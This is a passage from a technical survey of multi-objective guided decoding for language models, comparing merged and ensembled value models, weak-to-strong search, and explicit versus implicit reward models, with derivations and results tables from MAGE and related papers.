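In MAGE, the merged implicit model had the best hypervolume of all the methods on the trade-off between faithfulness and summary quality, 4.2% above Bone Soup without guidance. As with the regressors, the comparison has no repeated training runs, so a difference of this size is only weak evidence.

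### Weak-to-strong search

The extra passes take much less compute if the two policies are small. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a small tuned policy and its small reference policy to steer a much larger model, without merging any models.

Their method compares pieces of text instead of single tokens. In the main settings for the smaller tasks, it works like this:

1. Keep four partial answers to the prompt.
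2. Have the large model write four continuations of each, five tokens long. This gives sixteen candidates.
3. Score each candidate with the log-ratio of the small policies, summed from the prompt onward.
4. Keep the best four and repeat until the answers are complete, then return the one with the highest total.

The sum is essential here because the candidates have different prefixes. The large model writes all the text, so the answers stay fairly close to what it would write anyway. The method needs only text from the large model, so the two sides can have different vocabularies, and the large model can be one that is available only through an API. Re-weighting individual tokens, by contrast, requires a shared vocabulary and access to the large model's probabilities.

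Zhou and colleagues first tuned GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to write positive film reviews and good summaries. They then used it to steer models of up to 8 billion parameters. On summaries, their search method clearly beat the other guidance methods and came close to tuning the large models directly. On film reviews, re-weighting individual tokens did better when it was possible and its strength was well chosen. The researchers suggest that changing a review's sentiment often takes only a different word, such as "love" for "hate", whereas improving a summary requires changes to longer stretches of text.

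The next experiment used pairs of 7-billion-parameter models that other teams had released. It measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with its own answers and the result is corrected for length. One pair raised the win rate of Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 34.4% to 37.9% and that of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct from 16.0% to 20.1%, although the small tuned models' own win rates were only around 10%.

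This is a good argument for using the log-ratio as a signal in its own right. A small model may write mediocre answers but still have learned which of two answers people prefer, and subtracting the reference policy's log-probability removes much of what tuning did not change. In the same test, re-weighting individual tokens and best-of-$N$ sampling with the same scores mostly gave results between those of the small and large models. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the search also works for tasks with a correct answer, such as mathematics.

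### How well tuned policies merge

Merging implicit value models means merging policies, so research on policy merging is relevant. Most of that research measures the quality of the text a merged policy generates, which is an easier test than using the policy for guidance. A policy can generate good text as long as its most likely tokens are good, while guidance also depends on the ratios for less likely tokens.

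Merging policies tuned on different rewards goes back to *Rewarded soups* (2023), whose first author, Alexandre Ramé, later led the work on WARM. The paper uses the user's preference weights as merging coefficients and reports consistent success on several large-scale tasks. It also presents the method as a way to serve people with different opinions instead of imposing one group's preferences on everyone.

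Xie and colleagues use a model with only two weights to show that such an average can miss the best compromise. One reward is highest at (1, 1), while the other is highest at (3, −1) and falls four times as fast when the second weight is wrong. For a user who cares about both equally, the best weights are (2, −0.6), with an average reward of −2.6. Averaging the two single-reward solutions gives (2, 0) and an average reward of −3.5, because averaging doesn't account for how sensitive each reward is.

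Bone Soup's mixed rewards reduce this error. With mixtures of 60:40 and 40:60, averaging the two solutions gives (2, −0.58), which is almost perfect. Xie and colleagues prove that for two simple quadratic rewards, Bone Soup beats Rewarded Soups over at least the middle 71% of preference settings. But a preference of 80:20 lies outside the range of these two mixtures, so matching it would require extrapolating with a negative coefficient. The same approach could in principle improve a merged value model, but Xie and colleagues merged their value models using the plain preference weights.

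### Reinforcement learning and conflicts between models

The training method also affects how well models merge. In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, programming, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking. They trained one set by supervised fine-tuning and another by reinforcement learning with GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no value model. They then merged the models in pairs and measured how much performance each model lost on its own task.

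| Merging method | Average loss after supervised fine-tuning | Average loss after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 22% | 17% |
| Task arithmetic | 18% | 8.3% |
| TIES | 19% | 7.1% |
| DARE + TIES | 19% | 7.1% |

The advantage held for PPO as well as GRPO. In a comparison using TIES on three of the tasks, PPO models lost 3.4% on average and supervised models lost 13.0%.

Ren and colleagues offer three explanations. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, which already have a fairly high probability, so its weights need to change less. For mathematics, the total size of the change was 0.78, compared with 6.5 for supervised fine-tuning. The updates also shrink as the rewards for different answers become more alike, whereas those in supervised fine-tuning stay about the same size. Reinforcement learning also uses both good and bad answers, which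 the researchers believe makes the updates less biased.

Another experiment tested whether the supervised models were simply more fragile. Random weight changes as large as the one caused by merging did little harm to either kind of model, but moving toward the merged model harmed the supervised models much more. The problem was therefore a conflict between the specific changes the two models had learned.

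These results are encouraging for implicit value models from PPO, with two reservations. First, the tasks have answers that a program can check, and each task uses different prompts. Helpfulness and harmlessness can require opposite answers to the same prompt, which may produce conflicts that these experiments don't cover. Second, standard DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so the first explanation doesn't apply to it, although DPO also learns from both good and bad answers.

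Plain averaging, the method in MAGE, also benefited least from reinforcement learning, perhaps because it halves each task vector. The halving may matter less when the model is used for guidance than when it generates text. If half the change in weights produces roughly half the log-ratio, a developer can compensate by doubling the guidance strength. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

### Merging compared with training for the exact trade-off

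A merged policy may lose little performance and still be worse than one trained on all the objectives together. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) compares the two approaches using Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a test in which a model completes tasks in simulated apps. McClendon trained one model on the easiest tasks, one on harder tasks and one on both. On 168 new tasks, the merged models and the jointly trained model all succeeded roughly 12% to 16% of the time, with no statistically significant difference between them. The original model succeeded 6.6% of the time.

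The task vectors of the two specialists were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.10, so there was little conflict to resolve. But the test was too small to show that merging works as well as joint training. The merged models also scored lower than the unmerged ones on a finer measure that gives credit for partly completed tasks.

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested merging on the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. They used MODPO, an extension of DPO that trains a policy for one fixed balance between two objectives. With Alpaca-7B, an open model from 2023, they trained policies at helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They then tried to match policies trained directly at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, either by merging the two neighbouring policies or by using the nearest one unchanged. They also tried using the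 nearest policy from a set of only three, at 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Average gap from direct training | Nearest of six policies | Nearest of three policies | Merge of two neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 1.06 | 2.01 | 1.11 |
| Harmlessness score | 2.32 | 2.79 | 1.18 |

The averages leave out the target of 0.5, because the set of three already contains a policy trained for it. Merging halved the gap in harmlessness compared with the nearest of six policies, but did not reduce the gap in helpfulness. The difference from direct training was not significant in five of ten comparisons for the merged policy, and in only two of ten for the nearest of six policies.

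The test was also fairly easy for merging, because the two neighbours differed by only 0.2 in helpfulness weight, whereas Rewarded Soups merges policies from opposite ends of the scale. Each policy came from a single training run, and every merge was exactly halfway between its neighbours. Even so, the merged policy missed the helpfulness score by a wide margin at the target of 0.9. Tsoi and Dönmez recommend merging to fill gaps between existing policies, and training directly when the exact balance matters.

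## Whether one merged model can replace an ensemble

A developer who has a helpfulness scorer and a harmlessness scorer can run both and add their scores, weighted by the user's preferences, without merging them. A merged model takes less compute to run but only approximates that weighted sum. How much accuracy it loses depends on how different the scorers are and on whether the developer compares next tokens or longer pieces of text.

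### The case for combining outputs

Prediction ensembling can combine reward models that differ in architecture, size and pre-training, because each model only has to score the same answer. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this as an advantage over WARM, since models with different origins make the ensemble more diverse.

An ensemble also keeps the individual scores. Suppose five reward models give one answer 2.0 each and give another answer 6, 0, 1, 2 and 1. Both answers average 2, but the second average depends on one high score. A developer can lower the reward when the models disagree, which discourages the policy from producing such answers. A merged model returns a single score, so the disagreement is lost. This may matter less than it seems, because according to Ramé and colleagues, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that plain averaging often does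 about as well as more complex formulas that account for uncertainty.

Adding outputs is also justified for value regressors because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. So if each regressor correctly predicts its own reward for the same language model, the ensemble correctly predicts the combined reward for any preference weights.

Multi-objective decoding (MOD), which Shi and colleagues published in 2024, combines the outputs of policies by taking a weighted sum of their logits at each token. Logits are the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each policy's probability to the power of its preference weight, multiplying the results and rescaling them. Suppose a helpfulness policy gives "water" a probability of 0.4 and "ammonia" 0.6, while a harmlessness policy gives them 0.99 and 0.01. With equal weights,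 the combined probability of "ammonia" is 11%. Averaging the two probabilities would give 30.5%, so a very low probability from one policy lowers the result more when logits are combined.

The rule follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If policy $i$ is optimal for reward $r_i$, and all the policies share a reference policy and a penalty strength $\beta$, then

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{\mu_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \mu_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big).$$

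The right-hand side is the best policy for the weighted reward. This result is exact for whole answers, but combining and rescaling the policies one token at a time only approximates it. The policies must also share a vocabulary, so MOD is less flexible than an ensemble of reward models.

Xie and colleagues compared MOD, which combines the policies' outputs, with Rewarded Soups, which merges their weights. MOD's hypervolume was 3.7% lower for helpfulness and humour, 1.4% lower for faithfulness and summary quality, and 2.8% higher for helpfulness and harmlessness. Combining outputs therefore had no consistent advantage for policies that generate the text themselves, even though it has the better theoretical justification.

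### Why merging can come close

Merging can imitate an ensemble because a small change in a network's weights changes its output almost in proportion. Let $\theta_0$ be the starting model, and let $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ be the task vectors of two scorers. For a fixed input, a scorer's output is approximately

$$r(\theta_0 + \tau_i) \approx r(\theta_0) + g \cdot \tau_i,$$

where the gradient $g$ lists how fast the output changes with each weight. Both scorers started at $\theta_0$, so the same gradient applies to both. If the first scorer has merging coefficient $m$ and the second has $1-m$, the merged output is approximately

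$$r(\theta_0) + m\, g\cdot\tau_1 + (1-m)\, g\cdot\tau_2 \;\approx\; m\, r(\theta_1) + (1-m)\, r(\theta_2),$$

which is the ensemble's output. For example, if the starting model would score an answer at 1.0 and the two task vectors change that by +0.6 and −0.2, the scorers return 1.6 and 0.8. An equal merge adds half of each change and returns 1.2, the same as the average of the two scores.

Ramé and colleagues use this argument to explain why merged reward models and ensembles had similar accuracy on new summaries. The argument requires the two sets of weights to be close together. The largest term that it leaves out is

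$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,m(1-m)\,(\theta_1-\theta_2)^{\top} H\, (\theta_1-\theta_2),$$

where $H$ describes how the output curves as the weights change. This term grows with the square of the distance between the two models. It also depends on the user's settings, because $m(1-m)$ is 0.25 for an equal merge and only 0.09 for a merge of 0.9 and 0.1. Users who want an even balance therefore get the least accurate approximation.

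For guided decoding, the merged scores don't have to equal the ensemble's. Xie and colleagues expect the two to differ in scale but rank responses similarly. If the merged model returned half the ensemble's score for every token, doubling the guidance strength would restore the ensemble's behaviour.

### What merging loses when the scorers have different skills

The output layer gives the simplest case in which the approximation fails. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the lists of features that the two networks compute from an answer, and let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the weights of their scalar heads. The scores are $w_1 \cdot f_1$ and $w_2 \cdot f_2$. Suppose that merging the lower layers works perfectly, so that the merged network computes the weighted average of the two lists of features. The merged score is then

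$$\big(m w_1 + (1-m) w_2\big)\cdot\big(m f_1 + (1-m) f_2\big).$$

Multiplying this out and subtracting the ensemble's score, $m\,w_1\cdot f_1 + (1-m)\,w_2\cdot f_2$, leaves

$$\text{error} = -\,m(1-m)\,(w_1 - w_2)\cdot(f_1 - f_2).$$

In the earlier toy network, with weights of 1 and 3 in one copy and 3 and 1 in the other, the error is $-0.25 \times (-2) \times 2 = +1$, so the merged network returned 4 instead of 3.

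With scorers for different objectives, the error will often be negative. Suppose there are two features, an answer's usefulness and its safety. The helpfulness scorer has the head $(2, 0)$ and the harmlessness scorer has $(0, 2)$. Each scorer is good at detecting the quality it was trained on but may miss part of the other.

| | Features in the helpfulness scorer | Features in the harmlessness scorer | Ensemble score | Merged score |
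|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | (1.0, 0.4) | (0.4, 1.0) | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Answer B | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.9) | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The ensemble scores answer A higher, and the merged model scores answer B higher. Merging halves the weight on usefulness and mixes a good measurement of it with a poor one. The resulting error affects only answer A, whereas an equal error on both answers would not have changed their ranking.

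WARM benefits from the same effect. Its models all learn one objective, so a feature that only one of them detects and rewards is often noise, which is why merging reduced the influence of memorised labels. When models learn different objectives, such a feature may be what the developer trained that model to recognise, so WARM's success is weak evidence that merging scorers for different objectives will work.

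The formula also shows why a shared initial head helps. WARM's shared head makes $f_1 - f_2$ smaller by limiting how far the features move, and it makes $w_1 - w_2$ smaller because the heads start out identical. The error is a product of the two differences, so it shrinks quickly. If the heads in the example had started at $(1, 1)$ and moved only to $(1.2, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 1.2)$, the error on answer A would be −0.12 instead of −0.6.

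A head trained for helpfulness is a poor starting point for a harmlessness scorer, so a developer might first train one head to predict the average of the rewards and then fine-tune every scorer from it. This remains a suggestion, and it would address only one source of error. Lower layers also multiply one set of weights by the output of another, so similar errors can arise throughout the network.

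### The normalising term in implicit value models

Implicit value models have no scalar head, but converting logits into probabilities introduces a different error. A policy's log-probability for a token is the token's logit minus a normalising term, which makes the probabilities at that prefix sum to one. Suppose merging averages the logits perfectly. The merged policy then satisfies

$$\log \pi_{\text{merged}}(z \mid s) = \sum_i \mu_i \log \pi_i(z \mid s) + c(s), \qquad c(s) = -\log \sum_{z} \prod_i \pi_i(z \mid s)^{\mu_i}.$$

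The extra term $c(s)$ depends on the prefix $s$ but not on the next token $z$, so it adds the same amount to every candidate token at a given prefix. The choice of token is therefore the same as with an ensemble. The reference policy doesn't change this, because both methods subtract the same log-probability for it.

The bonus matters when the system compares text with different prefixes, because it is zero where the policies agree and grows with their disagreement. Suppose only two words can follow one prefix, and one policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With equal weights, the average log-probability of either word is −1.20. The merged policy gives each word a probability of 0.5, or a log-probability of −0.69, so the bonus is 0.51. If both policies give the two words 0.5 each after a second prefix, the ensemble and the merged policy both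 return −0.69. The ensemble therefore scores a word lower after the first prefix than after the second, while the merged policy scores them equally.

For ranking finished answers to the same prompt, this bonus is purely an error. With perfect policies, each policy's total log-ratio equals the reward minus a constant for that prompt, up to the factor $\beta$, so the ensemble's weighted total ranks finished answers exactly by their weighted reward. The merged policy adds a bonus at every prefix where the policies disagree, so it can favour an answer just because of that disagreement.

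Beam search compares partial answers with different prefixes, so this error can affect it. Xie and colleagues nevertheless improved a merged implicit model's results on the summary task by adding beam search. Keeping four partial answers, with a lookahead interval of ten tokens, raised the hypervolume from 2.676 to 2.933 and nearly doubled the running time. The merged signal was evidently good enough to search with, but they did not run the same search with an ensemble, so it is unknown how much the extra term hurt the results.

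### Ensembles and merged models in MAGE

MAGE directly compares the two approaches for value models trained on different objectives. Xie and colleagues guided Bone Soup's steered model with either a weighted sum of separate value models or one merged value model. The table gives the hypervolumes. Its merged implicit models use plain averaging.

| Trade-off | No guidance | Explicit, ensemble | Explicit, merged | Implicit, ensemble | Implicit, merged |
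|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful–humour | 9.457 | 10.952 | 10.088 | 9.647 | 9.614 |
| Faithful–summary | 2.563 | 2.582 | 2.501 | 2.636 | 2.676 |
| Helpful–harmless | 6.873 | 7.175 | 7.036 | 7.118 | 7.022 |

Merging explicit regressors lowers the hypervolume by 7.9%, 3.1% and 1.9%, while merging implicit models changes it by −0.3%, +1.5% and −1.3%. In their overview of the results, Xie and colleagues say that merged guidance trails by just 1.9% on the two conversation trade-offs, but that figure is correct only for helpfulness against harmlessness. The loss on helpfulness against humour is 7.9%.

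Even the correct percentages make merging look better than it is, because the steered model produces most of the hypervolume without guidance. A fairer measure is the share of the gain from guidance that merging keeps. On helpfulness against humour, the explicit ensemble adds 1.495 to the unguided hypervolume and the merged regressor adds 0.631, so merging keeps 42% of the gain. On helpfulness against harmlessness, it keeps 54%. On the summaries, the ensemble adds almost nothing, and the merged regressor does worse than no guidance.

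Merged implicit models keep 83% of the ensemble's gain on humour and 61% on harmlessness, and they gain more than the ensemble on the summaries. Most of these gains are small, and without repeated training runs some of the differences could be due to chance. The paper's main results also include higher figures for merged implicit models (9.654, 2.724 and 7.168), all above the ensemble's. Those models were merged with the Bone Soup method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merging weights instead of adding outputs.

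The head-and-feature formula could explain the large loss on humour. The helpfulness and harmlessness reward models were trained on the same conversations, while the humour model was trained on jokes. Regressors that predict such different rewards may rely on features that differ more, which would make the error larger. But a difference in scale could also explain part of the loss. Xie and colleagues describe choosing the guidance strength for each task, and if the merged regressor's values are smaller, the same strength steers the model less. Comparing the ensemble and the merged regressor at a range of strengths would separate the two explanations.

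### Running costs

Merging saves more forward passes as the number of objectives grows. The table counts forward passes per token, including the steered model's own pass where there is one, and assumes all the models are the same size.

| Method | Passes for $M$ objectives | Two objectives | Five objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | $M$ | 2 | 5 |
| Explicit, ensemble | $1 + M$ | 3 | 6 |
| Explicit, merged | 2 | 2 | 2 |
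| Implicit, ensemble | $1 + 2M$ | 5 | 11 |
| Implicit, merged | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The figure for the implicit ensemble follows Xie and colleagues, who count a separate reference pass for each objective. Their policies all share one reference, so a system could run it once per token, which would reduce the count to $M + 2$.

In timing tests with Llama-2-7B, merging cut the running time of both explicit and implicit guidance nearly in half, making their speeds comparable to MOD's. Bone Soup without guidance was the fastest because it runs only one model.

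Merging also saves memory when all users have the same preferences. A model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 GB at two bytes per weight, so five regressors take 70 GB and a merged one takes 14 GB. But a merged regressor fits only one preference setting, while an ensemble can serve any number of settings with the same five regressors because the preference weights are applied to their outputs. A server that keeps six merged regressors in memory for six users with different preferences needs more space than the ensemble, unless it rebuilds them as requests arrive. In MAGE, the steered model also changes with the user's settings, so an ensemble of regressors removes only part of the need to store or rebuild models for each setting.

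An ensemble is more attractive when the scorers are small, the objectives are few, or the users have many different settings. Merging makes more sense for many large scorers and a few fixed settings. Running several reward models may also be practical in best-of-$N$ sampling, which scores each answer once, at the end, whereas in guided decoding every extra model has to run at every token.

### Controllability

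Xie and colleagues claim that merging also makes the output follow the user's settings more reliably than an ensemble does. The table gives their controllability scores as the number of pairs, out of 55, whose rewards are in the wrong order.

| Method | Helpful–humour | Faithful–summary | Helpful–harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Bone Soup, no guidance | 1 | 2 | 2 |
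| Explicit, ensemble | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Explicit, merged | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Implicit, ensemble | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Implicit, merged | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The merged value models never do worse than the ensembles. But for each kind of value model, the total difference is only two pairs out of 165. The pairs also aren't independent, because one unusually good or bad result can put several of them in the wrong order.

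Xie and colleagues suggest that merging works better because it is a form of early fusion. The merged model develops a single way of balancing the objectives inside the network, so its output changes smoothly with the preference weights. An ensemble is a form of late fusion. It combines the outputs of models that may have learned different internal reasoning, and those outputs may conflict.

MOD's results count against this explanation. MOD also combines the outputs of separate models, but it has only one pair in the wrong order, the fewest of any method in the table. Rewarded Soups, which merges single-reward policies, has five. All five are on the summary task, where both methods' results lie close together, so small random differences could easily change their order. The average squared distance between neighbouring results was 0.043 for MOD and 0.046 for Rewarded Soups, so tighter spacing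 can't explain why Rewarded Soups did worse. Both methods combine policies, not value models, but the early-fusion argument should apply to them too.

Adding scores doesn't cause reversals by itself. If a system knows the exact rewards of a fixed set of answers and picks the one with the highest weighted sum, raising the weight on helpfulness can't make it switch to a less helpful answer. Such an answer would have to make up for the loss by being more harmless, and it would then already have won under the old weights, when harmlessness counted for more. Reversals must therefore come from something else, such as errors in the value models, choosing one token at a time, or changes in the steered model.

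Another possible explanation is that merging weakens the guidance. If merging weakens features that only one value model detects, the guidance changes the steered model's choices less and may cause fewer mistakes. The beam-search results fit this explanation. Searching harder with the same merged model raised the hypervolume in all five configurations, but it also raised the number of reversed pairs from one to two or three. If the explanation is right, reducing an ensemble's guidance strength should also make it more controllable but somewhat lower its hypervolume.

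### Models that don't share a starting point

The first-order argument depends on a common starting model, and training on the same data can't replace that. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains six policies on simulated control tasks, such as making a robot run fast without using too much energy. Each policy makes a different trade-off between teachers with conflicting preferences. The policies learn from a shared buffer of past experience, and performance dropped sharply when the researchers removed it. But the policies are independent networks whose weights are never averaged, and users pick the one that suits them best.

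Averaging two policies trained independently from a shared buffer would be much riskier than merging two versions of Llama. The buffer gives both networks the same examples, but it doesn't make their hidden units correspond the way shared pre-training does. The networks also have no common set of weights at which to calculate the gradient. Some image classifiers failed the linear connectivity test even though they had started from identical random weights and trained on the same data.

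LEMUR computes rewards as a weighted sum of the outputs of separate reward models, one for each teacher. These models share no weights. They are small networks, so running all of them takes little compute, and each additional teacher requires one more model. With three and four teachers, the resulting policies stayed close to policies trained on the true rewards.

Adikari and colleagues also compared LEMUR with PbMORL, a method that trains a single reward model on all the teachers' labels. That model predicts several reward components, and preference weights combine them into one score. On a hopping robot, LEMUR's hypervolume was 3.67 million, compared with 2.27 million for PbMORL. On the other three tasks, the difference was within one standard deviation. A jointly trained model can therefore sometimes replace separate scorers without merging, but conflicting labels may make it less accurate.

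They also tested whether the reward models ranked situations in the same order as the true rewards. The rank correlation was 0.945 for the hopping robot and 0.520 for a robot arm closing a drawer. A similar test would be useful for merged value models. A developer could score the likely next tokens at a few thousand prefixes with both the ensemble and the merged model, then compare the rankings. This would measure how closely the merged model approximates the ensemble before differences in guidance strength or in the steered model affect the text.

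## Whether the regressor or the policy gives the more reliable signal

Merging passes on the errors of the value models that go into it, so before merging, a developer has to decide whether to train regressors or derive value estimates from tuned policies. The evidence, two direct comparisons in guided decoding and one careful study of reward models for finished answers, doesn't consistently favour either.

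### How each kind can go wrong

The log-ratio formula assumes an optimal policy. Real policies fall short of this, and the resulting errors can be worse than a uniformly weaker signal. PPO trains on the policy's own answers, so a good word that the policy rarely samples may get little credit for a long time. Here is the earlier bleach example with an invented policy whose training stopped early.

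| Next word | True value | Reference probability | Log-ratio, optimal policy | Probability, stopped policy | Log-ratio, stopped policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 1 | 0.60 | +0.13 | 0.75 | +0.22 |
| cold | 2 | 0.10 | +1.13 | 0.12 | +0.18 |
| ammonia | −3 | 0.30 | −3.87 | 0.13 | −0.84 |

The stopped policy has learned to avoid "ammonia", though less strongly, and a higher guidance strength would make up for that. But it also wrongly ranks "water" above "cold", and changing the guidance strength can't fix that.

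A regressor needs good labels and suitable training answers, but not a good policy. For example, most of the training answers containing "ammonia" might be warnings never to use it. Those answers earn a high harmlessness reward, so the regressor learns to predict a high reward when the word appears. If the steered model tends to follow "ammonia" with mixing instructions, the regressor will guide it toward those instructions.

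Regressors and policies can both inherit errors from their training signal. In MAGE, the regressors and the PPO policies learned from the same small reward models, so a mistake in a reward model can affect either. A policy trained with DPO avoids the separate reward model but still learns from any errors in the human labels.

### What happened in MAGE

The ensemble results give the best comparison of explicit and implicit guidance because they leave out the effects of merging. Xie and colleagues found that explicit guidance did clearly better on helpfulness versus humour, with a hypervolume of 10.952 compared with 9.647 for implicit guidance. The two were close on helpfulness versus harmlessness, and implicit guidance was slightly ahead on faithfulness versus summary quality.

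The table shows how much each kind added to the hypervolume of the unguided steered model. The merged figures are for plain averaging.

| Trade-off | Explicit, ensemble | Implicit, ensemble | Explicit, merged | Implicit, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful–humour | +1.495 | +0.190 | +0.631 | +0.157 |
| Helpful–harmless | +0.302 | +0.245 | +0.163 | +0.149 |
| Faithful–summary | +0.019 | +0.073 | −0.062 | +0.113 |

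Only the humour difference is large. Merging cuts the regressors' lead on humour from 1.305 to 0.474, so a developer who plans to merge gains much less from choosing regressors than one who plans to use an ensemble. The other differences are small enough that a second set of training runs might reverse them.

Xie and colleagues blame the humour policy. They say that its KL divergence from the reference policy repeatedly exceeded the limit during PPO, which forced them to stop training early, and that the poorly converged policy gave a noisy value signal. The humour regressor was trained by ordinary regression and converged quickly. They conclude that explicit models are the safer choice when a preference is hard to optimise.

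This explanation is plausible, and the summary results fit a broader version of it. The faithfulness regressor trained least steadily, and explicit guidance did worst on the trade-off that includes faithfulness. So perhaps whichever model trained badly gives the worse guidance. A developer could sensibly act on that idea, but it undercuts the claim that regression is generally the more stable method. The idea also rests on two cases that Xie and colleagues explained after seeing the results. The KL curves they publish come from policies for a question-answering task, so readers can't see how badly the humour policy trained.

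There are at least two other explanations for the humour gap. One is that the implicit values contained little new information. Xie and colleagues say these values come from the same policies they had merged into the steered model, so the guidance mostly exaggerates what that model already does. If the reference policy gives "water" a probability of 0.7 and the steered model gives it 0.9, guidance from the steered model itself at a strength of 1 raises the probability to 0.97. Anything the policies never learned about humour is missing from both the steered model and the guidance, but a separately trained regressor can supply it.

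Alternatively, the regressor may have been better at exploiting the humour scorer, the small classifier that both supplied the regressor's targets and judged the final answers. The GPT-4 comparison left out implicit guidance, so there is no independent check on whether explicit guidance produced funnier answers than implicit guidance.

An experiment that takes fairly little compute could separate these explanations. A developer would train several new humour policies with different random seeds and KL penalties, saving each at several points in training, and then use each saved policy to guide the same steered model at a range of strengths. If poor convergence is the problem, guidance should improve as the policies do, and the best of them should come close to the regressor. If the gap stays the same, something else is causing it. Scoring the outputs with a second humour judge that was not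 used in training would show whether the regressor's lead is real. The developer could also test the predicted values directly by sampling many continuations after each candidate word and comparing their average reward with the prediction.

### Two reward models that differ only in how they compute the score

MAGE's two kinds of value model differ in their training data, loss and training algorithm, so even a clear result would be hard to interpret. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) removes those differences by training both kinds of reward model from the same language model, on the same preference pairs, with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The explicit one scores a finished answer with a scalar head, and the implicit one scores it with DPO's log-ratio. Earlier researchers had found that implicit reward models tend to rank unseen answers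 less accurately than explicit ones, but nobody had satisfactorily explained why.

Razin and colleagues' proposed explanation is that an implicit model learns about particular tokens, while an explicit model learns about meaning, as far as the network's internal states represent it. Their simplest case has one-word answers and a network in which only the output layer is trained. Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the only training pair prefers "yes" to "no". In this example, training the implicit model raises the logit for "yes" by 1, lowers the logit for "no" by 1, and leaves the logits for "sure" and "nope" unchanged.

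| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.40 | 0.697 | +0.55 |
| sure | 0.30 | 0.192 | −0.45 |
| no | 0.20 | 0.047 | −1.45 |
| nope | 0.10 | 0.064 | −0.45 |

The implicit model gives "sure" and "nope" the same score because their probabilities changed only through the rescaling that makes all probabilities sum to one. Razin and colleagues prove that, in this setting, an implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen answers stays at 50% however long training lasts. An explicit model can do better because its head learns a direction that separates the internal state for "yes" from the one for "no". If pre-training has put "sure" near "yes" and "nope" near "no", the explicit model will rank the new pair correctly.

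Longer answers can be worse than a tie. Let $h$ stand for the internal state after reading some text. When training takes one small step on a pair with winner $y^+$ and loser $y^-$, the explicit score of a different answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes by

$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\big\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive number. The score rises if the new answer's internal state is more like the winner's than the loser's, whatever words it contains.

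For the implicit model, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token in the new answer with a token in the training answers. Each pairing compares the internal states just before the two tokens, then multiplies the result by a coefficient. For token $a$ in the new answer and token $b$ in the winner, the coefficient is

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - \pi(a \mid \text{context of } b) - \pi(b \mid \text{context of } a) + \langle \pi,\pi'\rangle.$$

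The first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The last term measures how similar the next-token probabilities are in the two contexts. If both contexts have the starting probabilities from the table, it equals 0.30. Pairing "yes" with "yes" gives $1 - 0.4 - 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.5$, so the score goes up. Pairing "sure" with "yes" gives $0 - 0.3 - 0.4 + 0.3 = -0.4$, so the score goes down. The coefficient is most negative for two different words that would each be likely in the other's place, such as synonyms. Training on one good answer can therefore lower the score of another that says the same thing in different words.

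Razin and colleagues derive these results for a network whose lower layers stay fixed, but nobody trains reward models that way in practice. In their experiments, they trained all the weights.

### The tests

The first experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The preferred answers expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement, in four fixed wordings each, such as "In my view, the answer is yes" and "My judgement: no". The reward models were trained from four small language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original wordings perfectly, on new prompts as well as old ones. When the researchers changed the wording to phrases like "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

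A model that had learned nothing useful about the new phrases would score 50%, so a score of 2% means that the implicit models consistently preferred the wrong answer, as the negative coefficients predict. The test is artificial, though, because it uses only a handful of stock phrases, which put little pressure on the models to learn anything except the words.

The second, more realistic experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three random seeds for each. The researchers trained one set of reward models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general conversations, and another on RewardMATH, a dataset of math solutions. A "token shift" keeps the subject but changes how the text is written. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French or Spanish. For RewardMATH, the researchers used math problems from RewardBench. A "domain shift"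 changes the subject, for instance from conversation to math and code.

| Training data | Test | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Token shift | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Token shift | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 50.5% | 51.7% |

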